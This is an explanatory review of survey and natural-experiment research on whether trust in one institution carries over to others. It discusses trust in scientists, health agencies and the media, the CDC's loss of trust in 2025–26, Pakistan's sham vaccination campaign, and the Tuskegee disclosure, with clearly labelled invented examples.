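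American surveys found similar links during the pandemic. *Trends in US public confidence in science and opportunities for progress* describes one that questioned people in five states seven times between April 2020 and March 2021. It combined trust in the leaders of federal health agencies, in the CDC's information and in Anthony Fauci, the scientist who became the public face of the government's advice, into one score, so we can't tell from it which of the three mattered for vaccination.

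### What the 68-country study measured

*Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (Cologna, Mede and colleagues, 2025) is one of the largest studies of trust in scientists. Between November 2022 and August 2023, 71,922 people answered the same online questionnaire in translation. Twelve questions asked how competent, honest, well-meaning and open scientists are, and the average score was 3.62 out of 5. People rated scientists' competence highest, at 4.02, and their openness lowest, at 3.33.

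Cologna and colleagues asked mainly about attitudes to science rather than particular facts, such as whether a vaccine is safe. Trust in scientists correlated with trust in scientific methods at 0.47. People who trusted scientists more were more willing to rely on their advice and more likely to believe that science benefits "people like me". After controls for other characteristics, they were also more in favour of scientists taking part in policymaking (a standardised effect of 0.26). These links are fairly strong, but some are between attitudes that are hard to tell apart. The team had to drop a question about confidence in science from its models because it overlapped too much with the other measures.

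The models added controls first for age, sex, education, income, religion and place of residence, then for political and social views, then for attitudes to science, and finally for features of each country. Age, sex and similar characteristics made very little difference to trust. As in Schneider's surveys, the same score may not mean quite the same thing in every country.

### Climate change and other disputed subjects

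People who trust science more are more likely to accept the scientific consensus on global warming and to support climate policies. But people divide along political lines more over climate than over most scientific subjects. *A four-level model of political polarization over science* compared how voters in ten European countries responded to several scientific claims. Their responses differed most clearly by political leaning on the claim about climate change, but acceptance of the claims was high in all political groups.

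Respondents were least likely to accept two other claims, one about the safety of genetically modified food and one about tax rates and tax revenue. Scientists largely agree that such food is safe, so doubts about it suggest that trust in science does not carry over to every finding. But the wording of the tax claim did not match what most economists think, so people who rejected it were closer to the experts than those who accepted it. A researcher who counted acceptance as trust in science would still give those who rejected it a lower score.

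Some people may reject a scientific finding because they dislike the policies that might follow from it. *The surprising truth about trust in science* (Pearson, 2026) quotes Kathleen Hall Jamieson, who studies science communication, as arguing that people often object to these policies and not to the science itself. For example, someone who dislikes regulation has a reason to doubt global warming that has little to do with how honest or competent climate scientists are.

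### Universities

Researchers have hardly studied whether people who trust universities believe what their scholars publish. Gallup asks about confidence in higher education but does not also test what people believe about vaccines or the climate, and the Global Trust Inventory combines universities with scientists. Most of the existing evidence is about people who have studied at a university, which is different from trusting universities. A graduate may think her degree was a waste of money and still accept what the medical faculty says about measles, and someone who never went may admire universities.

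People with a university education trust scientists only slightly more than others do. In the 68-country study, the standardised effect of a university-level education was 0.035, a few hundredths of a point on the five-point scale. In most countries there was little or no credible evidence of any effect. Trust was also no higher in countries where pupils scored better in science or where governments spent more on education. However, Zils, Metag and colleagues, who followed people in Switzerland from 2016 to 2022, found that less educated people had less interest or trust in science.

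Scientific knowledge seems to matter more for some beliefs. *Beyond deficit and coexistence* reports that it correlated at −0.50 with belief in conspiracy theories and −0.28 with mistrust of science, while conspiracy belief and mistrust correlated at 0.34. The partial correlation formula from the previous section lowers that 0.34 to 0.24 among people with the same knowledge, so knowledge accounts for only part of the link. The −0.50 is also unusually strong, since CREST's *Conspiracy Theories and Extremism*, a meta-analysis from a research centre on security threats, gives an average correlation of only −0.13 between conspiracy belief and health or scientific literacy.

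Low trust in universities may be a poor guide to what people think of research. Pearson cites the sociologist Gordon Gauchat, who says that from the mid-1990s some American politicians mobilised people who had become critical of higher education, partly because it was expensive. Cologna and colleagues found that people who favour social hierarchy trust scientists less, and suggest that such people may see universities as places that weaken hierarchies. However, their survey asked about scientists, not universities. A direct test would be to ask the same people how much they trust universities and what they believe on several subjects, then compare those with the same education, party and trust in scientists.

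### The news media

Studies of trust in news have looked more at conspiracy theories and disinformation than at accurate knowledge. In *Paranoid beliefs and conspiracy mentality are associated with different forms of mistrust*, a survey in three countries, trust in the media correlated at only −0.12 with conspiracy mentality, the general tendency to explain events by secret plots. The link shrank to −0.05 after controlling for other kinds of trust. Trust in informal sources correlated at +0.13 with conspiracy mentality. Thielmann's *On the interplay of (dis)trust, conspiracy beliefs, and populism* describes similar work by Roland Imhoff and colleagues, in which people with a strong conspiracy mentality were less inclined to trust powerful sources, such as governments and mainstream media, but no less inclined to trust sources without power.

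Whether trusting the news makes people better informed must depend on which news they trust. According to Pearson, social media platforms were the most common source of information about science in 53 of the 68 countries. Someone who trusts a careful newspaper and someone who trusts a careless video channel might give the same answer to a question about "the media" but end up with very different beliefs.

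A larger body of work studies media use, which need not involve trust. Borukhson, Fegert and Lorenz-Spreen (2026), in *Diverging associations of traditional versus social media with government trust*, analysed 20 rounds of a survey that ran every two weeks in the United States and Germany from May 2024 to February 2025. Each round had at least 1,500 respondents per country, and the samples were 16,679 people in the United States and 11,277 in Germany. People who got more of their news from newspapers, broadcasters and their websites trusted the government more, and people who got more from social media trusted the government less. The link with social media depended on how much traditional news people also followed, especially among the young, and was strongest among older people and opposition supporters.

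The survey did not measure beliefs about any disputed fact, so it can't show that social media misinformed people. Opposition supporters may simply look for news that is critical of the government and find more of it online.

### Conspiracy belief and distrust

Distrust is more strongly linked to conspiracy belief than trust is to vaccination. Across the 67 pandemic studies, the average correlation between conspiracy belief and trust in public authorities was −0.23. If half of people distrusted the authorities and half believed a conspiracy theory, a correlation of this size would mean that about 62% of those who distrusted the authorities believed the theory, compared with 38% of those who trusted them. The correlation varies widely between studies and depends heavily on the institution. The table gives correlations from the three-country survey and from *Looking for Ties with Secret Agendas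 During the Pandemic*, which covered Belgium and France.

| Correlation of conspiracy mentality with trust in | Belgium | France | Three-country survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political institutions | −0.57 | −0.58 | −0.34 |
| Medical and scientific institutions | −0.43 | −0.39 | not measured in this form |
| Science | not measured in this form | not measured in this form | −0.01 |
| The legal system | not reported | not reported | −0.20 |
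| Medical staff | −0.08 | 0.01 | not reported |

In Belgium and France, people who suspected secret plots trusted doctors and nurses about as much as anybody else, but distrusted the institutions that employed or advised them. A parent might well think the health agency is hiding something and still ask her family doctor about it.

At the high end, *Conspiracy Theories, Trust in Science, and Knowledge during the Third Wave* found a correlation of −0.77 between belief in 17 conspiracy theories and trust in science among 363 people in Cyprus. Part of any such correlation may come from how the terms are defined, since Thielmann notes that distrust of powerful people is a defining feature of conspiratorial thinking. Asking people whether officials hide the truth and then whether they trust officials measures nearly the same thing twice.

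Correlations between regions are also much stronger than correlations between people. *Beyond deficit and coexistence* reports a correlation of 0.34 between conspiracy belief and mistrust of science among people within a region, but 0.68 between regional averages. Averaging removes much of the variation between individuals, so the larger figure is a poor measure of how well one person's mistrust predicts that person's beliefs.

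Distrust is one of many correlates of conspiracy belief. In CREST's meta-analysis, conspiracy belief had an average correlation of 0.54 with feeling discriminated against, 0.40 with feeling threatened, and −0.18 with analytical thinking. The studies it combined questioned people only once, so these correlations don't show what causes conspiracy belief.

### Three reasons a correlation can mislead

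**Belief may shape trust.** People may trust the sources that agree with them, as the two hearers did when they judged the agency by its claim about the vaccine. A survey taken afterwards would find that people who trust the agency believe in the vaccine, even though their belief came before their trust.

In *‘Follow the science’*, Seyd, Hamm and colleagues (2024) tested whether people have more trust in those they think agree with them. In February 2022 they surveyed 1,501 people in Britain and 1,499 in the United States. Respondents placed themselves, scientists and politicians on scales between reducing infections and protecting the economy or personal freedom. People who thought politicians shared their position on lockdowns trusted politicians more. There was no such link for scientists, after controls for party, education, religion, age, fear of the virus and general belief in science.

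Other opinions about scientists did correlate with trust in them. People who strongly agreed that scientists' predictions about infections had often been wrong rated their trust almost 1.9 points lower, on a scale from 0 to 10, than people who strongly disagreed. But distrust may have made people remember the failures. People who thought that scientists had predicted badly or broken the Covid rules also trusted politicians less, but the belief that politicians had broken the rules had no significant link with trust in scientists. This looks like trust transfer in one direction, from advisers to the politicians who relied on them, but a single survey can't establish that.

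**Party may drive both trust and belief.** Pew found that 90% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans have confidence in scientists. Suppose that 80% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans accept some claim about the climate, that the parties are the same size, and that trust and belief are unrelated within each party. The overall correlation between trust and belief would still be 0.15, which is larger than the average correlation between trust and vaccination in the pandemic studies.

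The direction of the party effect varies between countries. *Have people had enough of experts* surveyed 5,000 people in Brazil, Poland, Serbia and the United States in late 2022. Populist voters in Poland and Serbia trusted both health authorities and political institutions more than other voters did, but in Brazil and the United States they were more likely to distrust expert bodies. Populists governed Poland and Serbia at the time, but Jair Bolsonaro was also still president of Brazil, so holding power cannot be the whole explanation. What leaders tell their supporters about experts probably matters too. Cologna and colleagues found no credible link between trust in scientists and left–right position in 41 countries. Elsewhere, trust was higher on the left in some countries and on the right in others, and they also suggest that leaders' messages play a part.

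Many researchers compare people who support the same party, but this can remove too much. If a party leader attacks scientists, and supporters then lose trust and refuse a vaccine, the leader affected them partly through trust. Comparing only people within the party would hide some of that effect.

Trust can make people's beliefs less accurate if the source is wrong. In the American studies from the pandemic, people who trusted President Trump were less willing to get the vaccine and more likely to believe conspiracy theories, while trust in other institutions mostly had the opposite links. A survey that averaged trust in the president and the CDC could find no link with vaccination, because the opposite links would cancel out.

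People can also be too ready to believe. *The role of epistemic trust and epistemic disruption in vaccine hesitancy* measured mistrust and credulity separately, and compared people of the same age, sex, income, education and skill at reflective reasoning. Credulity had correlations of between 0.11 and 0.17 with various Covid conspiracy beliefs, about the same as those for mistrust. It is unclear whether teaching credulous people to trust more would help them.

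High trust in scientists can exist alongside false beliefs about health. Pearson reports two surveys by the Edelman Trust Institute, a think tank. In one, 76% of people in 28 countries trusted scientists. In the other, 70% of people in 16 countries believed at least one false or unproven health claim, such as that the risks of childhood vaccines outweigh their benefits. If both figures held for the same population, at least 46% of people in it would both trust scientists and believe such a claim. Some of these people may not know that scientists reject the claim.

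### Following the same people over time

Interviewing the same people repeatedly can help show whether trust or belief changes first. The table below gives invented scores out of 10 for two people's trust in science and willingness to be vaccinated, in four rounds of interviews.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fay, trust | 9 | 7 | 9 | 7 |
| Fay, willingness | 9 | 9 | 7 | 7 |
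| Gus, trust | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Gus, willingness | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |

Across all eight pairs of answers, the correlation is 0.8, because Fay usually trusts science more than Gus does and is usually more willing to have the vaccine. Within each person the correlation is zero, so when Fay trusts science more than she usually does, she is no more willing than usual to have the vaccine.

An older method, the cross-lagged panel model, tests whether trust in one round predicts willingness in the next, after allowing for willingness in the first. This can mislead. Suppose each person has one usual level for both trust and willingness, their answers vary around it at random, and the differences between people are as large, relative to the random variation, as in the table. Earlier trust and earlier willingness will then each get a weight of 0.44 in predicting the next round's willingness, although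 trust and willingness don't affect each other. This happens because one answer is an unreliable guide to a person's usual level, so the other answer adds information. The random-intercept version of the model estimates each person's usual level separately, then tests whether people who were above their own usual trust in one round are above their own usual willingness in the next.

*Longitudinal analysis shows possible distinct patterns of associations between conspiracy beliefs* (Adamus, Šrol and colleagues, 2026) applied both methods to three rounds of answers from 925 adults. With the older method, distrust of institutions and conspiracy belief each predicted the other in later rounds. The random-intercept model did not confirm this, which suggests that the apparent effects came from lasting differences between people. That weakens the case for the vicious circle that some researchers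 describe, for example in *Conspiratorial Claims and Institutional Distrust in Canada's Online Ecosystem* (Desblancs-Patel, Chan and colleagues, 2026). However, three rounds give few chances to observe people changing their minds. Thielmann thinks the influence runs both ways but finds stronger evidence that low trust leads to conspiracy belief than the reverse.

In Slovenia, Kirbiš and Branilović (2026) asked 488 people four times how ideologically divided they thought society was, how much they trusted science and healthcare, and whether they intended to have a Covid-19 vaccine. In the first round, all three were correlated, and people who saw more division had more trust. These correlations weakened in later rounds and were no longer statistically significant. The random-intercept model gave no evidence that people who came to see more division then lost trust or became less willing to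 have the vaccine. But people with consistently higher trust reported stronger intentions to be vaccinated throughout.

Kirbiš and Branilović conclude that trust is the key predictor of vaccination intention. That may be true, but a common cause is hardest to rule out when the evidence is a lasting difference between people. Someone who has had good doctors all her life, or whose family and political party think well of medicine, could have high trust and high willingness to be vaccinated in every survey round without either affecting the other. With 488 people, the study could also have missed small changes within individuals.

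In Germany, Borukhson and colleagues found that lower trust in the government came before heavier social media use, the reverse of what they had expected. They also describe a 2022 panel study by Sebastián Valenzuela and colleagues in which belief in disinformation came before a fall in trust in the media, and each then reinforced the other. Both findings could be true, since they concern trust in different institutions and the first is about social media use, not belief.

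An earlier change does not necessarily cause a later one. Germany's governing coalition collapsed in November 2024, in the middle of the survey, and such a crisis could lower trust immediately and send people to social media over the following weeks. Panel surveys also lose respondents over time. The Swiss study went from 1,051 respondents in 2016 to 122 in 2022, and people who keep answering questions about science for six years are probably more interested in it than those who stop.

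## Events that changed trust in one institution, and what followed elsewhere

Many things can change a person's trust between rounds of a panel survey. A sudden event narrows down the possible causes. If trust in one institution jumps or collapses at a known date, and the event did not directly affect a second institution, a later change in trust in the second is much better evidence of transfer than a correlation is. But almost all events directly affect both institutions, and most disputes about these studies are over what else the event changed.

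### A new president

The most direct test comes from *Dynamic Landscape of Institutional Trust*, a study that surveyed 26,423 Americans over six waves between April 2020 and January 2023, using quotas to make the sample resemble the population. After Joe Biden beat Donald Trump in November 2020, trust in the presidency rose among Democrats and fell among Republicans. The researchers then looked at institutions that they believed the change of president had not directly affected.

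For up to a year afterwards, Democrats expressed more trust in public institutions, scientists and the media, and Republicans expressed less. This is positive spillover. Republicans also showed negative spillover, because they came to trust the police and their personal networks more, which partly made up for their lost trust in the presidency.

The time-lagged analysis related changes in trust in the presidency to later trust in other institutions. This helps show the direction of influence, since a fall in trust in scientists in 2021 cannot have lowered trust in the presidency in 2020, but it does less to rule out common causes. The invented figures below show four people's changes on a five-point scale.

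| | Change in trust in the presidency | Later change in trust in scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Hana, Democrat | +3 | +0.4 |
| Ivan, Democrat | +1 | +0.4 |
| Jean, Republican | −1 | −0.4 |
| Karl, Republican | −3 | −0.4 |

The best-fit line for all four people gives 0.16 points of later trust in scientists for each point of trust in the presidency. But Hana gained three times as much trust in the presidency as Ivan, and no more trust in scientists. Within each party the link is zero, so the whole pattern could come from what each party's leaders were saying about scientists that year. A link among people of the same party would be much stronger evidence of transfer. The study's main results describe Democrats and Republicans as groups, so they do not rule out the influence of party leaders.

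Other events between the waves could also have lowered Republicans' trust in scientists or journalists, whatever they thought of the presidency. Covid vaccines arrived in December 2020, Trump's supporters stormed the Capitol in January 2021, and the new administration then tried to make vaccination compulsory for many workers. Some public institutions also answer to the president. A Republican who distrusted Biden had a direct reason to distrust the CDC, because Biden appointed its director. Trust in scientists and the media is a cleaner test, because most scientists and journalists do not work for the government.

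The parties had also begun to move apart before the election. *COVID-19 and vaccine hesitancy* reports a panel study from March to August 2020 in which Democrats' trust in the media began at an average of 3.61 on a seven-point scale and Republicans' at 2.73. Neither party's trust changed significantly, but the Republicans' trend was significantly more negative than the Democrats'. If these trends continued, some of the later gap would have opened whoever won.

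Trust in the CDC had moved much more. In New Hampshire, the gap between Democrats and Republicans in trust in science agencies such as the CDC grew from 10 points to 64 between March and July 2020, almost entirely because Republicans lost trust. Their own party held the presidency, so a loss of trust in the presidency cannot explain the fall. The fall coincided with a reversal in what Trump was saying about the CDC, which conservative media amplified. People seem to have taken their view of the agency from a leader they trusted. Trust in one source can therefore affect trust in another through what a leader says, and it can lower that trust as easily as raise it.

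The six-wave study proposed a network model to explain both positive and negative spillover. In a simple model of this kind, institutions are points joined by positive or negative links that pass on changes in trust. Suppose, with invented figures, that a Republican loses 3 points of trust in the presidency. A link of +0.2 from the presidency to scientists lowers trust in scientists by 0.6 points, and a link of +0.5 from scientists to universities then lowers trust in universities by 0.3. A link of −0.1 from the presidency to the police raises trust in the police by 0.3.

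A model like this can describe almost any pattern if the signs of its links come from the data it is supposed to explain. A harder test is whether the same links predict what happened when the president next changed, in January 2025. In the Gallup poll discussed earlier, Democrats' confidence in the police fell by 16 points after Trump returned. FOX 26 Houston's *Less than a third of Americans have confidence in US institutions* reports that in the same poll, Republicans' confidence rose by 73 points in the presidency and by 18 points each in the military and the police. Their confidence in the Supreme Court did not rise, although conservatives hold six of the nine seats.

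In 2025, confidence in the police moved in the same direction as confidence in the presidency in both parties. After the 2020 election, Republicans' trust in the two had moved in opposite directions. Republicans came to trust the police more when Trump lost and again when he won, so a link between trust in the presidency and trust in the police that is always positive or always negative cannot explain both increases. Perhaps Republicans saw the police as an alternative to Biden's government and later as part of Trump's. The media fit the earlier pattern better. According to Deseret News, Democrats' confidence in newspapers, the criminal justice system and large technology companies each fell by at least ten points in 2025. But Gallup asks different people a different question, so this is only a rough check on the model.

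Spillover that lasts about a year would fit the pattern in long panel studies, where political trust moves with events but is stable over decades. In a 19-year Swiss panel, 58% of respondents ended within one point of where they started on a ten-point scale.

### The fall in trust in the CDC

The upheaval of 2025 began inside the CDC, an institution that state and local health departments, doctors and medical societies all dealt with. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Poll* (2026), conducted with the de Beaumont Foundation, a public health charity, surveyed 2,205 American adults on whether they trusted the health recommendations of several agencies and compared the answers with those from a year earlier.

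| Trust in health recommendations from | Spring 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CDC, all adults | 77% | 50% |
| CDC, Democrats | 92% | 34% |
| CDC, independents | 77% | 47% |
| CDC, Republicans | 63% | 67% |
| State health department, all adults | 80% | 66% |
| Local health department, all adults | 82% | 70% |

The CDC's own loss of trust seems to come from changes at the agency rather than spillover from the presidency. In spring 2025, some months after Trump returned to office, 92% of Democrats still trusted the agency's recommendations. Their trust collapsed over the following year, when new leadership replaced the vaccine committee and began to change the agency's advice. In 2026, 68% of respondents thought leaders' personal beliefs had too much influence on federal health agencies' recommendations, and 60% thought the agencies had made too many decisions without following standard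 processes.

State and local departments are the better test of transfer. Trust in them fell by 14 and 12 points, about half as much as trust in the CDC. In the common-cause model, a parent who thinks two institutions depend on the same system reasonably loses some trust in the second when the first fails. State departments depend on the CDC for money, data and, until recently, much of their advice. But trust in them could also have fallen without any transfer. In the same poll, 61% said that federal health agencies had cut programmes too much, and a person whose local clinic closed because of the cuts might think less of the local department for that reason alone.

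Comparing states that stopped following the CDC's childhood vaccine schedule with states that kept it would be one way to tell these explanations apart. If people distrust state health departments because the departments pass on the CDC's advice, trust should have fallen less in states that publicly rejected that advice. The comparison would have to be among supporters of the same party, since most of the states that dropped the schedule have Democratic governments.

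Earlier figures show that trust in local departments can move separately from trust in the CDC. *Change in confidence in public health entities among US adults between 2020–2024* reports that high confidence in the CDC fell from 82% in February 2020 to 56% in 2022. Over the same period, confidence in the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, fell by 25%, confidence in state health departments by 16%, and confidence in professional medical organisations by 26%. The pandemic is an obvious common cause, because all of them gave advice about it. Between 2022 and 2024, confidence in local health departments rose by 19% and in people's own doctors by 5%, while confidence in the CDC rose slightly to 60%, a change that was not statistically significant.

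The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania has surveyed a panel of Americans about these institutions since 2021, replacing members who leave. The table shows the share who were confident that each source was providing trustworthy public health information. The FDA is the Food and Drug Administration, which licenses medicines.

| | Sept 2024 | Feb 2025 | Feb 2026 | Aug 2026 |
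|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDC | 72% | 67% | 60% | 61% |
| FDA | 73% | 67% | 62% | 59% |
| NIH | 74% | 67% | 62% | 61% |
| Own doctor, nurse or other provider | 88% | 88% | 86% | 87% |

Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) dates the decline in trust in the health agencies to the start of Trump's second term and Kennedy's confirmation as health secretary. The detailed results suggest that part of it came before Kennedy could have had any effect. Interviews for the February 2025 round ended on 10 February, three days before the Senate confirmed him. By then the CDC had lost 5 of the 11 points it would lose by August 2026, the FDA 6 of 14, and the NIH 7 of 13. These losses were nearly the same even though the agencies do very different work. The early decline looks more like spillover from the presidency, or the public's guess about what the new administration would do to the agencies, than a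 response to Kennedy's actions.

The two sets of polls differ widely on the size of the fall. Between April 2025 and April 2026, confidence in the CDC went from 66% to 62% in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's wave-by-wave figures, while trust in its recommendations went from 77% to 50% in the Harvard polls. The polling company SSRS recruited respondents for both 2026 surveys from the same large panel, so the difference probably comes from the questions. Similar shares gave the strongest answer in 2026 (12% had "a great deal" of trust in the recommendations and 13% were "very confident" in the information), so the difference is among people with milder views. For example, someone might still believe the CDC's count of measles cases after rejecting its new vaccine schedule.

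Measured against Harvard's figure for the CDC, state health departments lost about half a point of trust for every point the CDC lost. Measured against Annenberg's, they would have lost more than three times as much as the CDC, which would make transfer from the CDC an odd explanation. The two polls asked different questions, so mixing them is not legitimate, but the comparison shows how much the apparent strength of a spillover depends on how well a survey measures the original shock.

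People's confidence in their own doctors barely changed. If distrust of the CDC were spreading through medicine, or if Americans had become more negative about everyone, that confidence should have dropped too. Most people know their own doctor's record far better than a federal agency's, so this result fits the earlier calculation, in which a parent who had already seen an agency make five correct statements lost very little trust in it after an error elsewhere.

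In December 2025, a journalist asked Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, about his agency's loss of trust. He suggested that it was part of a general decline in trust in medicine, citing a 2024 study in which the share of adults with "a lot" of trust in hospitals and doctors fell from 71.5% in April 2020 to 40.1% in January 2024. The Annenberg researchers replied that most of that decline took place during the pandemic, and that trust in doctors was fairly flat from 2023 on, both in their own data and in the data Makary had cited. The general decline is therefore a poor explanation for a drop in trust in the FDA that began after September 2024.

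In a February 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 82% of adults had confidence in the American Heart Association, 77% in the American Academy of Pediatrics and 73% in the American Medical Association, compared with 60% in the CDC. Respondents were also asked whose advice they would accept if the CDC and the pediatricians' academy disagreed about vaccinating newborns against hepatitis B, as the two had since January. 42% chose the academy and 11% the CDC, while 32% were unsure and 16% would have accepted neither.

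A single round of answers cannot show that the academy gained trust at the agency's expense (negative spillover), and many of these people may always have preferred pediatricians to officials. Two thirds of respondents had confidence in the career scientists at the CDC, FDA and NIH, but only 43% had confidence in those agencies' leaders, so a good part of the distrust was limited to the leaders. Outside the health agencies, confidence in the Environmental Protection Agency's information about the effects of climate change on health fell from 73% in November 2023 to 53%. Vaccine advice can hardly have caused that drop directly, but the EPA is part of the same government.

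Party differences give the best clue to how much of this is trust or distrust spreading from the presidency. AP-NORC (2026), a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, asked about information from federal agencies in general. The share of Republicans with at least moderate trust in it rose from 26% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, while the share of Democrats fell from 72% to 41%. The table compares these changes with those from Gallup and Harvard.

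| Change in percentage points | Period | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the presidency | 2024–2025 | −58 | +73 |
| Confidence in the police | 2024–2025 | −16 | +18 |
| Confidence in the military | 2024–2025 | −21 | +18 |
| Trust in information from federal agencies | 2024–2026 | −31 | +23 |
| Trust in CDC recommendations | 2025–2026 | −58 | +4 |

In the first four rows, the parties moved in opposite directions by broadly similar amounts, as they would if people put more trust in whatever their own president controls. For each point of change in confidence in the presidency, confidence in the police changed by about a quarter of a point in both parties. But Republicans' trust in the CDC rose by almost nothing, though a third of them still distrusted it and had room to change their minds, while Democrats' trust in it fell as much as their confidence in the presidency.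 Some Republicans may have regained trust before spring 2025, when the Harvard series' comparison begins. Even so, the uneven change suggests that Democrats were mostly reacting to the agency's conduct and that Republicans' distrust from the pandemic years persisted after the people who had caused it were gone.

### A sham vaccination campaign in Pakistan

American polls measure attitudes, and the presidency affects so many institutions that its influence is hard to isolate. Some economists have instead studied what people did after a scandal with a known date. In early 2011 the CIA suspected that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. To get DNA from the children there, it recruited a Pakistani doctor, Shakil Afridi, who organised a hepatitis B vaccination campaign in the city without telling the health authorities. The nurses he hired did not know its purpose.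 American forces killed bin Laden in May, and *The Guardian* revealed the ruse on 11 July. The Pakistani Taliban, who had long preached against vaccines, used the news to accuse vaccinators of spying.

*In Vaccines We Trust?* (Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann, 2022) reports that, as a result, vaccination fell by 23% to 39% in the districts where Islamist parties had most support. The paper uses a method called difference-in-differences, which the invented figures below illustrate.

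| Share of children vaccinated | Born before the news | Born after the news | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Districts with little Islamist support | 60% | 58% | −2 points |
| Districts with strong Islamist support | 50% | 36% | −14 points |

Anything that affected the whole country equally, such as a vaccine shortage, should show up in both rows. Subtracting one change from the other leaves 12 points, or 24% of the strongly Islamist districts' starting rate of 50%. The method assumes that, without the news, vaccination would have changed by the same amount in both kinds of district. It also cannot detect any loss of trust that was the same everywhere, because the subtraction removes it.

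Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann compared 18,795 young children in 115 districts, measuring support for Islamist parties by votes in the 2008 election. Most Pakistani children who get the polio vaccine receive their first dose in their first three months. Parents of children born after the July 2011 disclosure were therefore deciding after the news, while most parents of children born before April that year had already decided. Vaccination rates at each age dropped after the disclosure where Islamist parties had a lot of support, but stayed much the same where they had little.

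Two further results suggest that lost trust caused this change in behaviour. After the disclosure, the authorities ran vaccination drives as often in strongly Islamist districts as elsewhere, so a cut in supply does not explain the fall. Parents in those districts also became less likely to take a sick child to a trained doctor and more likely to use informal doctors and traditional birth attendants. The fake campaign for one vaccine had damaged ordinary medical care as well as real campaigns for other vaccines, although the health service had no part in the ruse.

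The news was real evidence that a vaccinator might be a spy, but not that vaccines are dangerous, since the ones Afridi's team gave were, as far as anyone knows, safe. Yet vaccination fell more among girls than among boys, as one would expect if some parents believed the Taliban's claim that the polio vaccine was meant to sterilise Muslim girls. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann think that the disclosure made all the Taliban's claims more credible, including unrelated ones. For a parent who had heard a preacher link vaccinators to foreign plots, the news confirmed one thing the preacher had said, and in the model of how hearers judge sources by their claims, a confirmed claim raises trust in the source's next one. So the same news may also have caused negative spillover, in which losing trust in the health service raised trust in its opponents.

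The disclosure and the propaganda happened together, so the study cannot separate their effects. The declines were concentrated in districts where many people did not trust or follow mainstream media, and were larger where more people got their news from religious leaders and supported the Taliban. A vaccine scandal might do much less harm where no hostile movement is ready to exploit it.

Violence is a rival explanation. *Collateral damage from violent incidents* finds that attacks on Pakistani polio workers, and the resulting deaths and injuries, increased substantially after the ruse. Parents may have kept children away out of fear, or vaccinators may have stayed at home. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann reply that the campaign of killings began in July 2012, after all the children in their main sample had been born, and that many of the attacks were in the tribal areas on the Afghan border,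 which their survey did not cover. This answers most of the objection, though the youngest children were under three months old when the killings started.

The measure of vaccination also calls for some caution, because the study counted a child as vaccinated only if the interviewer saw the dose recorded on a vaccination card. Only 3.6% of parents said they had refused the polio vaccine, and the share was lower in the survey after the disclosure than in the one before. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann think parents overstate how often they vaccinate, which is likely, and they report that the share of families who had a card did not change. They also found more polio where one would expect it, in districts with more Islamist support. An increase of one standard deviation in that support was associated with 0.8 more cases per district, enough to double the average, and false answers to interviewers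 can't explain those cases.

*Eradicating polio in Pakistan* reports surveys in which only 25% of residents of the tribal areas along the border trusted vaccinators, compared with 61% in areas with little conflict. The ruse probably accounts for only some of this gap, because the tribal areas also had drone strikes, fighting and less contact with the state.

### The Tuskegee disclosure

For decades, United States government researchers followed hundreds of Black men with syphilis in Macon County, Alabama, and, without their knowledge, left them untreated even after effective medicines existed. The press exposed the research, usually called the Tuskegee study, in 1972. Alsan and Wanamaker, in *Tuskegee and the Health of Black Men*, asked whether other Black men afterwards avoided doctors who had no part in the study.

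"Tuskegee and the Health of Black Men" compares older Black men before and after the Tuskegee syphilis study was exposed in 1972, at different distances from its victims, and with other groups. An invented example shows why the comparison with other groups helps. Suppose that visits to doctors fall by 1.5 a year among older Black men near Macon County and by 0.4 among those far away, an extra fall of 1.1. Among older white men the figures are 0.3 and 0.1, an extra fall of 0.2. Whatever reduced visits near Macon County for everybody accounts for the 0.2, and the other 0.9 is specific to Black men who lived near the victims.

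After the Tuskegee study was disclosed in 1972, older Black men in the affected areas were more mistrustful of medicine, saw doctors less often both in and out of hospital, and died sooner. Alsan and Wanamaker estimate that the disclosure cut Black men's life expectancy at age 45 by up to a year and a half, or about 35% of the 1980 life expectancy gap between Black and white men. *Tuskegee, Trust in Doctors, and the Health of Black Men*, the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of their paper for general readers, describes many of these men as shunning hospitals and physicians after 1972.

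The study is unusual in combining evidence on trust, behaviour and health, and its health estimate has attracted the strongest criticism. A critic who reassessed the data in 2024 argues that the theory behind the comparison has no support, that the statistical methods are faulty, and that the article gives no credible evidence that the disclosure raised Black men's mortality. The critic accepts that a federal experiment of this kind could plausibly have created mistrust.

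The argument is weakest in its use of distance from Macon County. The story was national news, so Black men in Chicago could read it as easily as those in Alabama. Living nearby may have made it more vivid, or made a man more likely to know someone involved. But if hospitals or jobs near Macon County changed for Black men in particular in the 1970s, the effects of those changes would be wrongly attributed to the disclosure. The claim about deaths also requires more steps than the claim about trust, since the men had to lose trust, then miss care that was good enough to have kept them alive. A reader could doubt the estimate of a year and a half and still think it likely that the news made some Black men avoid doctors.

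Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann mention two studies with similar findings. Lowes and Montero (2020) found worse health in the parts of Central Africa where French colonial authorities had run campaigns against sleeping sickness long before. Das and Das (2003) described an Indian village in which fewer children were vaccinated after two mothers died in labour. The deaths had nothing to do with vaccines, and Das and Das suggest that families had stopped trusting the midwife who recommended vaccination. A study of one village can't rule out many other explanations, but it clearly shows how trust in one person's competence can carry over to their advice on something else.

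### Growing up during an epidemic

Unlike the misconduct in the Pakistani and American cases, epidemics test health institutions without necessarily discrediting them, and they happen in many countries. *Revenge of the Experts* (Eichengreen, Aksoy and Saka, 2020) combined records of epidemics since 1970 with the answers that more than 75,000 people in 138 countries gave to the 2018 Wellcome survey. It focused on people who had lived through an epidemic between the ages of 18 and 25, when, according to much research, people form lasting political attitudes.

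These people had the same views as others about science as an activity, but they trusted scientists less and thought less of the benefits of scientists' work. They were also more negative about vaccines and less likely to have had their children vaccinated. So the epidemics seem to have damaged trust in scientists but not in the scientific method, a distinction many surveys miss.

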